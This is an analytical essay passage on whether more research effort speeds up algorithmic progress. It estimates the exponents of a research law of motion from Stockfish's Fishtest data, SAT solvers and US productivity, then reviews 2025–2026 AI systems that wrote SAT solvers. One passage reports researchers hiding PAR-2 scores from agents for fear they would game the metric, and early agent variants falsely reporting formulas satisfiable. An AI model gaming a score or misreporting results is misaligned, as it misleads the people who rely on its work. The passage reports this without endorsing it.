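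When Stockfish's developers released version 17.1 in 2025, they called the reliable supply of testing resources "key for the progress of the engine". But the computing power needed for a test is not fixed. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest ends each test as soon as the result is statistically clear, and it scores games in pairs with five possible outcomes, which requires substantially less testing than counting wins, draws and losses. Better statistical methods can therefore increase the number of tests the same machines run per day.

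Fishtest's count of tests also leaves out some of the work that goes into the engine. The developers of Stockfish 18, released in 2026, can train its neural networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Those evaluations took a great deal of computing, none of which is counted. Stockfish has used neural networks since 2020, so this gap affects the later years of the data more than the earlier ones.

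For the input argument, then, the Stockfish result is evidence only that running more experiments speeds up progress. The data cannot show whether more programmers would have the same effect without more machines.

### Why smooth growth conceals λ

Stockfish yields usable estimates of both exponents because testing on Fishtest rose and fell in ways that efficiency did not. Most research histories are much smoother, and steady growth reveals only the ratio r. Taking logarithms of the law of motion shows why:

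ln(g_A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

With enough variation in the data, ordinary regression could estimate λ and β by finding the values that best predict g_A, the growth rate of efficiency, from efficiency A and research input I. But if A and I both grow exponentially, ln A and ln I are straight lines over time, and each is a rescaled copy of the other. Raising λ then has the same effect on the predictions as lowering β, so raising both in the right proportion leaves the predictions unchanged.

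Real data are never perfectly smooth, so they contain some independent variation, but the amount matters. Erdil and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if the correlation between ln A and ln I is ρ, *n* observations are only about as useful for estimating the exponents separately as n(1 − ρ²) observations would be if the two were uncorrelated. That is three quarters of *n* at a correlation of 0.5 and less than a fifth at 0.9.

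They apply this to US productivity, using data from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The output is total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The input is spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which approximates the number of researchers. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, and 1 − 0.974² is about 0.05, so the 67 yearly observations are only about as informative as three would be if the series were uncorrelated.

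As a result, economists can describe this history with very different exponents. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and find that β is about 3.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75, on the view that some of the fall in output per researcher comes from crowding, and uses a β of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fit both exponents and get 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β. These estimates give similar values of r but very different predictions for a sudden increase in research.

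| Choice of λ | β | r | Immediate effect of ten times the input on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, by assumption | 2.4 | 0.31 | 5.6 times |
| 1, by assumption | 3.1 | 0.32 | 10 times |
| 1.33, from the fit | 5.42 | 0.25 | 21 times |

Even this range understates the uncertainty. The fitted λ has a standard error of 0.82, and a test like the one for Stockfish gives a p-value of 0.13, so the US data do not rule out a λ of zero. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity must believe it "for independent reasons". That is a fair reading, but the data do not rule out a λ of 2 either.

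There is good independent reason to think that λ is above zero, since a field with no researchers would produce no better solvers, but this does not determine its value.

The estimates for solvers have the same problem, more severely. For linear programming, the 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.22 to 5.8, compared with 0.08 to 12.7 before any data. Ho and Whitfill, who applied the same method to AI, admit that some of its central estimates are unrealistic, with values of λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They hope that r is still roughly right even if the separate exponents are not. Chan and colleagues nevertheless average those exponents, to 1.40 and 1.01, when they project how quickly self-improving AI could accelerate. Their answer depends on the difference between the two exponents, which r does not determine.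 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is more careful. It notes that the level of technology has no natural units, and states its conditions only in ratios that data can identify.

### Whose effort counts?

The estimates so far take the number of researchers as given, but that number depends on whom one counts. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a chess engine, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. A narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because a new field starts small, and faster input growth means a lower r for the same progress. Chan and colleagues add that leaving people out doesn't change the estimate of r if their numbers grow at the same rate as everyone else's, since r depends on growth rates, not totals.

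For language models, the estimate of r can depend heavily on how research input is measured. When Ho and Whitfill used papers on language processing and deep learning as input, their central estimate of r was about 1.9, the highest of their three AI fields. They also used OpenAI's staff and computing power as input. Computing grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. If computing gets two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, input grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is just below 1, about half the estimate based on papers.

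Neither count is clearly right. A count of language papers leaves out the people who developed the residual connection, which lets a signal skip layers of the network. This component is common in language models, but its development drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than the companies did, in which case including it would raise r.

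Bloom and colleagues dropped several cases because of similar trouble. They wanted to study the price of light, which fell for centuries, but they could not work out which research to count because the fall involved electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. SAT solvers are more self-contained, though their developers also benefited from better programming tools and from problems that chip designers supplied.

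The largest omission for solvers may be the computers researchers used to test their ideas, which improved about as fast as the solvers did. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power made up half of research input and grew by 35 percent a year while the number of authors grew by 8 percent. Total input would then have grown by about 22 percent a year, and simple division would give an r of 1.6 for SAT solvers instead of 4.2. The claim that effort grew slowly would then be true of the number of researchers but not of their computing power. Epoch AI similarly notes that, across the whole record, faster machines may have let researchers explore more complex ideas, so software might have improved less without them.

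The pace of progress may also affect the amount of testing. Volunteers may lend Fishtest more computers when Stockfish is improving quickly, and developers may submit more tests when a new technique has opened up many promising changes. Either would make the estimate of λ too high. The estimate would be too low if people instead test more when improvements become scarce. Erdil and colleagues accept that such effects could overturn their result.

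Economists usually deal with such problems by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research input. For example, if a large donor withdrew machines from Fishtest for reasons unrelated to progress, researchers could measure how progress responded to less testing in the following months. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument with enough data but did not find one.

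An experiment would avoid the problem. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Their proposal is for AI research, and they warn that most organisations couldn't afford tests at the scale of the largest models. Experiments on solvers and chess engines would be much cheaper. Fishtest could randomly vary how many tests it runs each month, although volunteers might object to idle machines and the effects could take years to show.

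### Ten times the input

Until someone runs such an experiment, Stockfish provides the most usable numbers. Suppose the number of tests (I) rises tenfold overnight and stays there. The rate of progress is proportional to I^0.392, so it immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.392, or about 2.5. As efficiency (A) improves, further gains become harder to find, and the factor A^(−0.476) lowers the rate. The rate returns to its old level when A^0.476 has also risen 2.5-fold, at which point efficiency is 10^(0.392/0.476), or about 6.7, times its starting level. On the conversion Erdil and colleagues use, that is a gain of about 270 Elo points.

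The time this takes depends on the starting pace. If efficiency was rising by 55 percent a year and testing was constant apart from the increase, Stockfish would become 6.7 times as efficient in 2.3 years, compared with 5.6 years at the old level of testing. Its growth rate would then be back at 55 percent, whereas without the extra tests the rate would have fallen to 22 percent at the same efficiency. The increase in testing would make the same progress happen 2.5 times as fast, so ten years of progress would take about four.

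This speed-up is much less than tenfold, but still large for a field that had improved steadily for decades. Moving λ two standard errors in either direction gives an initial speed-up of between 1.7 and 3.5. Fishtest's testing did grow about tenfold, but over ten years, at 23 percent a year. A sudden tenfold increase might do less, because developers often need the result of one test before they can design the next. For a hundredfold increase, the formula gives a sixfold speed-up, with even less evidence to support it. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year.

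Ten times as many AI programmers would not automatically mean ten times as many tests, either. If volunteers didn't lend more computers, most of the extra changes would wait in a queue. Progress could still speed up if the AI systems proposed better changes or found ways to judge them with fewer games, but the formula gives every test the same weight, however good the idea being tested.

For SAT solvers, where research input is measured by the number of researchers, the same calculation gives a range too wide to be useful. The 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.39 to 11.3, so ten times as many researchers could speed up progress by a factor as low as 2.4 or as high as 200 billion.

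## Was progress smooth because the effort behind it was smooth?

Grace assumed that effort stays roughly stable over two or three years, which seems reasonable even though effort grew over decades. If she is right, a jump in progress within such a period probably has a cause other than a change in effort.

Her reasoning also suggests a test of the input argument. If progress was steady because effort was steady, then jumps should be rare while effort holds level, and a sudden increase in effort should change the pace. Under the law of motion, that increase should bend the efficiency curve. A jump in the curve means that someone found an unusually good idea or that the measurement changed.

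### Four explanations

Steady effort is only one of several possible reasons for a gradual record, and they lead to different forecasts.

| Explanation | Why the record looks gradual | Forecast when AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Steady effort | Human research input grew slowly and evenly | Progress speeds up, by an amount that depends on λ |
| Steady hardware | People could use or test new methods only as computers improved | Progress keeps pace with computing power, however many AI researchers there are |
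| Averaging | Many separate gains on many problems add up to a smooth total | No particular pace, but the total stays smooth if there are still many gains |
| Gradual difficulty | Each improvement is only a little harder than the last | AI researchers climb the same slope faster, without a sudden leap or wall |

All four explanations could be true at once. Effort and hardware are inputs to research, while averaging and gradual difficulty affect how those inputs turn into results. Only the hardware explanation gives a reason to expect the old pace to continue.

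If a field makes *n* independent gains of similar size a year, the yearly total typically varies by about 1/√n of its average. That is 10 percent with 100 gains a year and 50 percent with four. If AI researchers found ten times as many small improvements, progress would therefore be both faster and smoother. But the formula fails if a few gains are far larger than the rest.

### Jumps in the chess ratings

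According to Grace, nearly all the progress in chess engines between 2006 and 2013 came in one step. In late 2008, a private engine called Rybka 3 took the lead, and the top rating on the Swedish list jumped. AI Impacts measured the jump at about 200 points, or four years of ordinary progress. But the list's organisers had moved some engines at the same time to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average engine on the list gained 120 points. That leaves roughly 80 points for Rybka.

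Another rating list, CCRL, supports that estimate, and its hardware did not change that year. A participant in Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, posted an old copy of the list, which rated Rybka 3 at 3,229. That was 101 points above the previous Rybka and 152 above the best rival. So the jump was real, but about half the size shown on the Swedish list. A hundred points is two years of ordinary progress in chess, or about four years of software progress if half of ordinary progress came from hardware.

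Rybka had already made one jump in 2006, when version 1.2 led the next engine by 118 points. The 32-bit version rated 32 points lower than the 64-bit one, so hardware contributed to this jump too, but most of the lead came from the program.

Other breaks in the ratings are artefacts. On a third list, CEGT, all the top engines lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. The engines of 2011 were still available, so the best engines could not have become weaker, and Grace concluded that the organisers had changed their methods. An organiser of CCRL told her that its latest jumps probably came from experiments with how it calculated ratings. The lack of progress on the Swedish list after 2008 is also misleading. When Grace compared engines on equal hardware, the newer engine Komodo rated about 50 points above Rybka 4.1.

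The clearest jump came in August 2020, when Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network for judging positions, trained on millions of positions that the engine had already scored. It replaced a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts and tuned on Fishtest. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. The network raised Stockfish's rating by about 90 Elo points in two tests totalling 100,000 games.

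By Erdil and colleagues' conversion, this was equivalent to almost doubling computing power. They modelled Stockfish's history as a random process that allows for jumps, but their simulations still rarely produced a jump like this one. The full release had a larger lead over the previous version, which Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put at about 130 points, but that figure includes other improvements.

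How many years of progress this represents depends on the assumed pace. Stockfish's developers put their average gain over the five years to 2021 at about 80 points a year. At that pace, the initial jump was worth a little over one year, but the average includes the jump itself. In *SPCC*, a forum thread about an early test that showed a gain of 112 points, one member guessed that the old design would need about three years to catch up. That implies under 40 points a year, which seems low for an engine that had been gaining at least 80 a few years earlier.

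No surge of work on chess preceded the jump. A few people adapted the method from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, volunteers built the networks without a large community behind them. So an idea from a neighboring field produced a large jump in chess while effort on chess itself stayed fairly steady. The shogi programmers' work was also research effort, but no count of chess developers or Fishtest tests includes it.

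The jump also made a new series of smaller gains possible. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation, which put the old evaluation about 250 points behind the new one when developers deleted it in August 2023. The gap had therefore grown by about 160 points in three years, considerably more than the original jump.

### What averages hide

Progress on SAT solvers also sped up suddenly. On problems that appeared in two successive contests, Grace found that the best solving times fell by 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011, so the pace roughly tripled. The number of people publishing on SAT grew by only about 8 percent a year over the longer period, so effort is very unlikely to have tripled within two years.

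The contest did change its computers in 2011. The new processors had a slightly lower clock speed but a more recent design and four times as much cache (fast memory close to the processor), and the machines had sixteen times as much main memory. To explain the whole difference, the new machines would have had to run solvers about 1.8 times as fast as the old ones. Grace thought they probably weren't that much faster, but she did not check by running the same solver on both.

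The later comparison also included more hard problems, on which performance tends to improve more, but this accounts for little of the speed-up. In that comparison, 73 percent of the problems had initially taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 53 percent in the earlier one. With the earlier mix of short, medium and long problems, the later period's rate of improvement would have been about 32 percent instead of 36. Performance on randomly generated problems, which were new at each contest, also improved faster after 2009. On the harder ones, the yearly reduction in solving time rose from 23 to 45 percent.

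Even within one period, individual problems varied widely around the average. Across all 189 repeated problems, the ratio of later to earlier solving time was spread almost evenly between zero and one. Some problems took about as long as before, others were solved almost instantly, and a few took two to ten times as long.

Marques-Silva's comparisons of old and new solvers show this much more clearly. One of his tables, which Grace reproduces, gives the times of five solvers on nine problems. Here is a selection, in seconds.

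| Problem | Posit (1994) | Grasp (1996) | Chaff (2003) | MiniSat (2003) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| design_3 | over 1,800 | 3.93 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17 | 111 | 45 |
| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 99 | 72 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |
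| **Solved, out of nine** | **2** | **4** | **6** | **7** | **7** |

The time needed to solve the first problem fell from five minutes to a fiftieth of a second between one solver and the next, then barely improved. Others went unsolved until a particular solver appeared, and then took seconds or minutes. Yet the number of problems solved rises fairly evenly, from two to seven, because the jumps came at different times. In another of his tables, the time for a problem called pret150_25 fell from more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 to 0.21 seconds in 1996.

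A new technique can do this when it suits a problem's structure. The solver Grasp learned from each contradiction, which could rule out vast numbers of combinations that an older solver had to check one by one. The technique helped little on problems where each contradiction ruled out few combinations.

A 15,000-fold improvement within two years is far too large for faster chips to explain, even though the hardware is uncertain. But Marques-Silva's choice of problems exaggerates the typical jump.

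The tables also bear on gradual difficulty. SAT contests use problems whose solving times span about six orders of magnitude, so some are always just beyond the reach of current solvers, and a slightly better solver can finish a few more. This may be partly because of how organisers choose problems, as Grace suspected that they might keep those they expected to remain at a useful level of difficulty. The difficulty of a single problem may not be gradual. No solver in either table could finish c6288, so fourteen years of progress had no visible effect on it.

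Computer Go shows the same contrast between single results and long averages. In the Ing challenge, programs played strong young humans with a handicap. The best programs improved by an average of a little under one stone a year, but the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three-year period.

### When effort itself jumped

So progress can jump while effort is steady. The other half of the test is whether progress speeds up when effort suddenly increases, and chess has several possible examples of such an increase.

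Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that chess programs had recently improved much faster than hardware, particularly since programmers began publishing their engines' source code. Sharing code should make everyone in the field more productive. But his example was Rybka 3, whose code was private. He compared its rating of 3,202 on a computer doing 2.4 billion operations a second with Deep Blue's rating of 2,700 on one doing 11.8 billion. The 2.4 billion figure appears to be the clock speed of a four-core processor, which can do several operations per clock cycle, so Rybka probably had much more computing power than he assumed.

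Grace looked for a general speed-up after strong open-source engines appeared and did not find one, even though Houdini drew on them. But her data ended in 2013 and came from the rating lists with the problems described above.

The launch of Fishtest in early 2013 is a better case, because testing increased sharply and Adam Hair measured what happened next. During the trial period, Fishtest's author, Gary Linscott, wrote in the thread where lucasart discussed the project that up to six computers were testing at once. Chess for All Ages (2015) reports that by April 2015, Fishtest had used more than 250 years of processor time to play 165 million games. That equals more than a hundred processors running day and night since the launch.

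*Stockfish Progression* describes how Hair played monthly versions of Stockfish against one another on the same type of processor. Each pair played 100 games, with each version playing both sides of 50 openings. Stockfish made no net gain between September 2012 and February 2013. It then gained 216 points in twelve months, and 84, 80 and 90 points in the next three years. The 216-point gain cut the computing power needed for the same strength by a factor of about 4.5, and each later year's gain cut it by a factor of about 1.8.

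This looks like the bend that the law of motion predicts. The gain built up over many months, and no monthly version was more than about 45 points better than the one before. The pace then fell back even as the project grew, from 52 developers in May 2014 to the 162 that the Chessprogramming wiki lists for June 2018. That would be expected if volunteers had used up the easiest improvements early.

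But five months is a short baseline, and Stockfish may have been in a lull. Public rating lists also showed a smaller gain than Hair's, about 120 points in the first year, perhaps because Hair's versions played only one another. Fishtest improved the quality of testing as well as the quantity. Hair thought better tools had turned engine building from a mixture of art and computer science into "an engineering process". Stockfish had never been tested so thoroughly before, so it may have contained many small mistakes that were quick to fix.

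Participants in Hair's discussion pointed out that Stockfish's rivals Houdini and Komodo improved almost as much and at times shared first place, although neither used Fishtest. Their developers may have borrowed ideas that Fishtest had proven, as *Stockfish Progression* says they did, so the two engines are a poor control group. Still, the strength of the world's best engine at any time rose less abruptly than Stockfish's did. On the Swedish list, AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes Fishtest's launch.

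The largest sudden investment came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In December 2017 it presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate these games and reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 within four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Chess programmers objected that the match settings had weakened Stockfish.

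If we count AlphaZero as part of the record, a new method and a huge increase in computing power together achieved in hours what had taken other engines decades. But DeepMind never released the program, so it did not appear in the ordinary ratings. Its influence on them was indirect. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero on the same principles, and Leela's evaluations later helped to train Stockfish's networks. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* describes the 2020 network as combining Stockfish's fast search with the kind of evaluation that AlphaZero and Leela use. A forecaster who looked only at Stockfish's ratings would have missed the jump in effort in 2017 and seen a jump in progress three years later.

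### Hardware as the steady input

Computing power was an input to all this work, and it grew far more than the number of researchers. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asked why software and hardware had improved at similar rates. Huge companies make chips through close coordination, whereas algorithms seemed to him to come from many small artisans who copy one another. He thought the similar rates were unlikely to be a coincidence when the processes were so different, so they probably had a common cause. The explanation that best fitted what he had heard was that decent ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful, but people can explore most of them only when computers get faster.

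Hanson later added a second way hardware could drive software progress. People may already know a better algorithm that is not worth using on small computers. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size *n* and a new one takes 1,000n. The old method is faster for problems smaller than 1,000, but the new one is ten times as fast at a size of 10,000 and a thousand times as fast at a million. If better computers let people tackle steadily larger problems, measured software progress will rise steadily for years, even without new algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that something similar may explain much of the measured gain in AI training, where a few changes help more at larger scales.

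Chess gives mixed support to these accounts. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz processor available in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. The machines of the time were therefore fast enough to run much better programs than anyone had written. But developers found many of Stockfish's improvements by playing millions of test games, which would have been impractically slow on the computers of 1994. This fits Hanson's first account, in which hardware limits the search for ideas.

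He also proposed a test based on the speed of single processors, which stopped following its old trend in 2004, by Yudkowsky's account, while computers gained more processors working in parallel. If hardware progress drives software progress, programs that run on one processor should have improved more slowly after that. This doesn't seem to have happened. Stockfish gained at least 80 points a year from 2013 in Hair's tests, which ran every version on a single thread. SAT solving times, which Grace's data add up across processors, fell faster after 2009 than before. But people can use many processors to improve a program that runs on one. A participant in *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* put Fishtest's usual size at 400 to 600 active cores. The test therefore counts against a simple link between processor speed and software progress, but not against the idea that researchers need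 computing power for experiments.

The match between hardware and software progress that prompted Hanson's question is also less close than it sounds. In one account that Grace quotes, hardware made simulations of magnetic materials about a thousand times faster between 1970 and 1995, and algorithms made them another ten million times faster. Software therefore contributed more than twice as many doublings as hardware. People often choose such cases because software did well, but the cases still weaken the claim that hardware and software improve at the same rate. A growing computer industry could also have drawn more people into both chip design and programming, in which case increased effort would explain the progress in both.

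Hanson concluded that if hardware is the key, self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains. That follows if computing power sets the pace, but if it is only one of several inputs, better ideas could still speed up progress. NNUE is an example of how much an idea can matter, because it replaced a formula that had been tuned through years of testing on Fishtest.

The steady growth of hardware needs explaining too. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep to Moore's Law. If so, uneven effort produced that steady growth. Under the law of motion, a company that wants to keep its pace when progress suddenly becomes twice as hard must multiply its research input by 2^(1/λ), which is 2 if λ is 1 and 4 if λ is 0.5.

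A company that kept to such a timetable might use AI researchers to meet it more cheaply, without moving any faster. A company worried about its competitors would probably speed up. We could not tell from the steady trend which to expect. SAT solvers and chess engines had no industry-wide timetable, so this explanation applies to them only through the chips they ran on.

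## What happened when AI systems began to write SAT solvers?

Since 2025, language models have done part of the research on SAT solvers. The resulting solvers have been entered in the same contest that recorded two decades of human progress, with the usual mix of problems, time limit and PAR-2 score. This is the most direct test of the input argument so far, because the researcher has changed while the type of program and the way it is scored have stayed the same.

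SAT is also an unusually easy field for AI to work in, because programs can check a solver's answers. If a solver reports that a formula has a solution, a checking program can plug in the values. A solver that reports no solution has to supply a proof, which another small program can check. A developer can therefore let a language model try hundreds of changes and throw out the faulty ones without reading the code.

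### The 2025 winner

Many recent winners build on Kissat, a solver by Armin Biere's group at the University of Freiburg. In 2024 a new version of Kissat came first in all three main-track rankings: satisfiable formulas, unsatisfiable formulas, and both together. The runners-up were far behind, even though they descended from earlier versions of Kissat, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*.

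In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) used three language models to modify Kissat for the 2025 contest. DeepSeek-R1 analysed the solver's strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 proposed new ones and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. Their AE framework, inspired by genetic evolution, keeps the variants that work best and develops them further over many rounds.

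This produced three solvers, each of which differs from its parent mainly in one function. Two of the functions adjust the scores that Kissat uses to decide which variable to guess next. The third controls restarts, in which the solver drops all its current guesses and begins again, keeping what it has learned from contradictions. Human researchers had earlier developed a version of Kissat that can also switch between two rules for choosing variables at each restart. It mostly uses the rule that has worked best so far but still tries the other, like a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. This is the "multi-armed bandit" in the new solver's name, AE-Kissat-MAB. The language models changed how the solver tracks how well each rule works and how much it experiments.

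AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track, which had 26 entrants. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, give these scores for it and for the runner-up, an entry from Biere's team:

| | AE-Kissat-MAB | Kissat-public |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 327 | 321 |
| PAR-2 | 2,265 | 2,423 |
| Satisfiable problems solved | 173 | 163 |
| PAR-2 on satisfiable problems | 716 | 1,397 |
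| Unsatisfiable problems solved | 154 | 158 |

The winner's overall score was 6.5 percent better than the runner-up's. Its whole lead came from satisfiable formulas, where its PAR-2 score was about half the runner-up's. On unsatisfiable formulas, it solved four fewer problems than the runner-up and finished outside the top three, although another AE solver came third.

The language models' share of the lead is harder to determine. The contest's graphs show 22 solvers but omit the bandit version of Kissat without the AE changes, so some of the advantage on satisfiable formulas may come from the human-made bandit method. *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), the official collection of solver descriptions, appeared in the month of the contest, so the language-model method was public from the start.

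### Seventy cycles of SATLUTION

The AE framework made small changes to a finished program. A month later, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) described SATLUTION, a system that let AI agents work on an entire solver, in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. The team, based mostly at the chip maker Nvidia, gave the agents five solvers from the 2024 contest, including that year's winner, so that they could combine the solvers' strengths.

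In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote the code. SATLUTION compiled the new solver and ran it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes, then on harder formulas with known answers, checking every solution and every proof. If the solver passed, SATLUTION timed it on all 400 problems from the 2024 contest, using a cluster of 800 computing nodes, and the planning model used the results to choose its next change. The cluster could test two solvers at once in 5,000 seconds, the time limit for a single problem. More machines would not have shortened the test, because each problem already had its own node. The seventy cycles therefore needed at least four days of testing, however quickly the models wrote code.

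Yu and colleagues ran the finished solvers on the 2025 problems, which had not been used to develop them. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB and 331 for Kissat-public. All these solvers ran on the same machines, so hardware does not explain SATLUTION's lead of 13. Hardware did affect the totals, though. AE-Kissat-MAB had solved 327 problems on the contest's own machines, seven fewer than in this comparison, and that difference is more than half the size of the lead.

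The developers of the 2025 gold medallist had described their use of language models, so Yu and colleagues are wrong to include it among the "human-designed winners" they say SATLUTION beat. They call it an "evolved solver" elsewhere in the same paper. Kissat-public better represents human work, and SATLUTION's best solver beat it by 16 problems.

The agents improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles, when they could make obvious changes such as combining strong features of the five starting solvers. After that, each cycle added less. They took about 50 cycles to overtake AE-Kissat-MAB on the 2024 problems and reached their best score near the end. Stockfish slowed in the same way after its first year on Fishtest, and the law of motion predicts such a slowdown when effort is constant and β is above zero.

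Eleven variants crashed on some problems, four gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine were much slower than their predecessors. Failures had been far more common in an early trial without written rules about what a correct solver must do. Of the 20 cycles in that trial, seven failed outright and eight made the solver significantly worse. Some changes made the solver stop and report that a formula was satisfiable before it had found a solution. Once the rules were in place, the agents also added new ones after each failure to avoid repeating it.

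The paper's appendix describes a good deal of human help, although its title calls the process autonomous. The agents often struggled when left to run by themselves, and people had to step in when the agents could not fix wrong answers or memory errors. The agents planned individual programming tasks well but, according to the team, "lacked sufficient domain-specific knowledge at the idea level". In the later stages, people chose the broad strategies and the agents carried them out.

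People also designed the tests and decided which results the agents saw. For the first 33 cycles, the team hid the PAR-2 scores from the agents because it worried that they would find ways to raise the score without making a better solver. The agents concentrated on the number of problems solved, which led them to work mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. Once they could see PAR-2, they turned to solving satisfiable formulas faster. So the improvement curve reflects at least one human decision about what to aim for, as well as the agents' own research.

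The whole process cost less than $20,000. The language models cost $1,938, and about 90,000 hours of processor time cost another $9,000 to $13,500, so testing the ideas cost five to seven times as much as producing them.

### Compared with an ordinary year

To judge these gains, we need to know how much the winning solver usually improves from one year to the next. The contest's published scores don't directly show this because the problems change, but in a talk, Biere showed how past winners performed on the 2022 problems.

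| Winner of | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 237 | 237 | 237 | 245 | 276 | 284 | 281 | 272 |

The average gain was five problems a year, but no single year looks like the average. The winning solver made no progress for two years, gained 31 problems in 2020, when Kissat first won, and lost ground in 2022 and 2023. (A new winner can do worse on these problems because it won its own contest on different ones.)

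SATLUTION's lead of 13 problems over the 2025 winner therefore equals between two and three years of average progress, but it is less than half the gain human developers made in 2020. The comparison is rough, because an extra problem may be harder to solve on one set than on another.

Yu and colleagues report that the work took a matter of weeks. If it took two months, the agents made progress at about sixteen times the average human pace. That figure is not a reliable forecast, because the agents' progress was already slowing and the two months would exclude the time people spent building the tests and writing the rules beforehand. A second run of seventy cycles, starting from the best solver of the first, would be a much better test of whether the pace can last.

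The agents started from finished solvers, as human entrants usually do, so it would be unfair to discount the result for that reason. In 2026 the contest gave Biere a special award for open-source solvers whose code "formed the basis of many SAT Competition winners", according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*.

### A new solver for every kind of problem

Contest entrants try to do well on a broad mixture of problems, but most solver users need to solve only one kind. A chip designer may check thousands of similar circuits and never see a scheduling problem. Specialised solvers would help such users, but experts rarely had the time to write them.

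Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) automated part of that work in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*. Leading solvers were too long and tangled for the language models they used, so the team wrote a simpler solver and put its most important decisions, such as when to restart, into seven separate functions. Their system, AutoModSAT, then used the model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite these functions for one set of problems at a time. The model served as coder, evaluator and repairer, and a full round usually took one or two minutes.

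On eleven sets of problems, AutoModSAT improved the simple solver's PAR-2 by about 40 percent and beat Kissat and CaDiCaL by about 30 percent on average. Sun and colleagues also gave a conventional tuning program 50 attempts, the same number as AutoModSAT, to adjust the rival solvers' settings, a comparison missing from the AE and SATLUTION results. AutoModSAT still had the best PAR-2 and solved at least as many problems on eight of the eleven sets.

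One exception was a set called Zamkeller, where tuned Kissat was far ahead, mainly because the tuning program had switched off two steps that simplify formulas before the search. AutoModSAT could not do the same because those switches were outside the seven functions it could change. The choice of what the AI may change can therefore matter as much as the quality of its ideas. As expected, AutoModSAT's solvers worked well on new problems of the same kind but did not carry over easily to other kinds.

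A year later, Green, Le Goues and Brown removed that restriction in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). They asked an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of problems. The agent saw 80 percent of the problems in each family and could test its solver on them without limit. They held back the other 20 percent to measure the result. On average, a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce, so the full set cost about $7,000.

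The specialists were on average five times as fast as solvers that had won past contests, including the time to check their answers. On 14 percent of the families, they were at least a hundred times as fast. They matched or beat the best of four past winners on 64 percent of the families. On the rest, an older general solver was still the better choice.

Many specialists gained their speed by working out what problem a formula encoded. One family of formulas encodes the problem of placing more rooks on a chessboard than it has rows, with no two rooks in the same row. The specialist recovers the chessboard from the formula and counts the rows instead of searching. Other formulas consist largely of conditions that an odd or even number of variables must be true. The standard method of learning from contradictions can take exponentially many steps on these, but elimination, the school algebra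 method for solving systems of equations, handles them quickly. Elimination is useless for most other formulas, so a general solver cannot rely on it.

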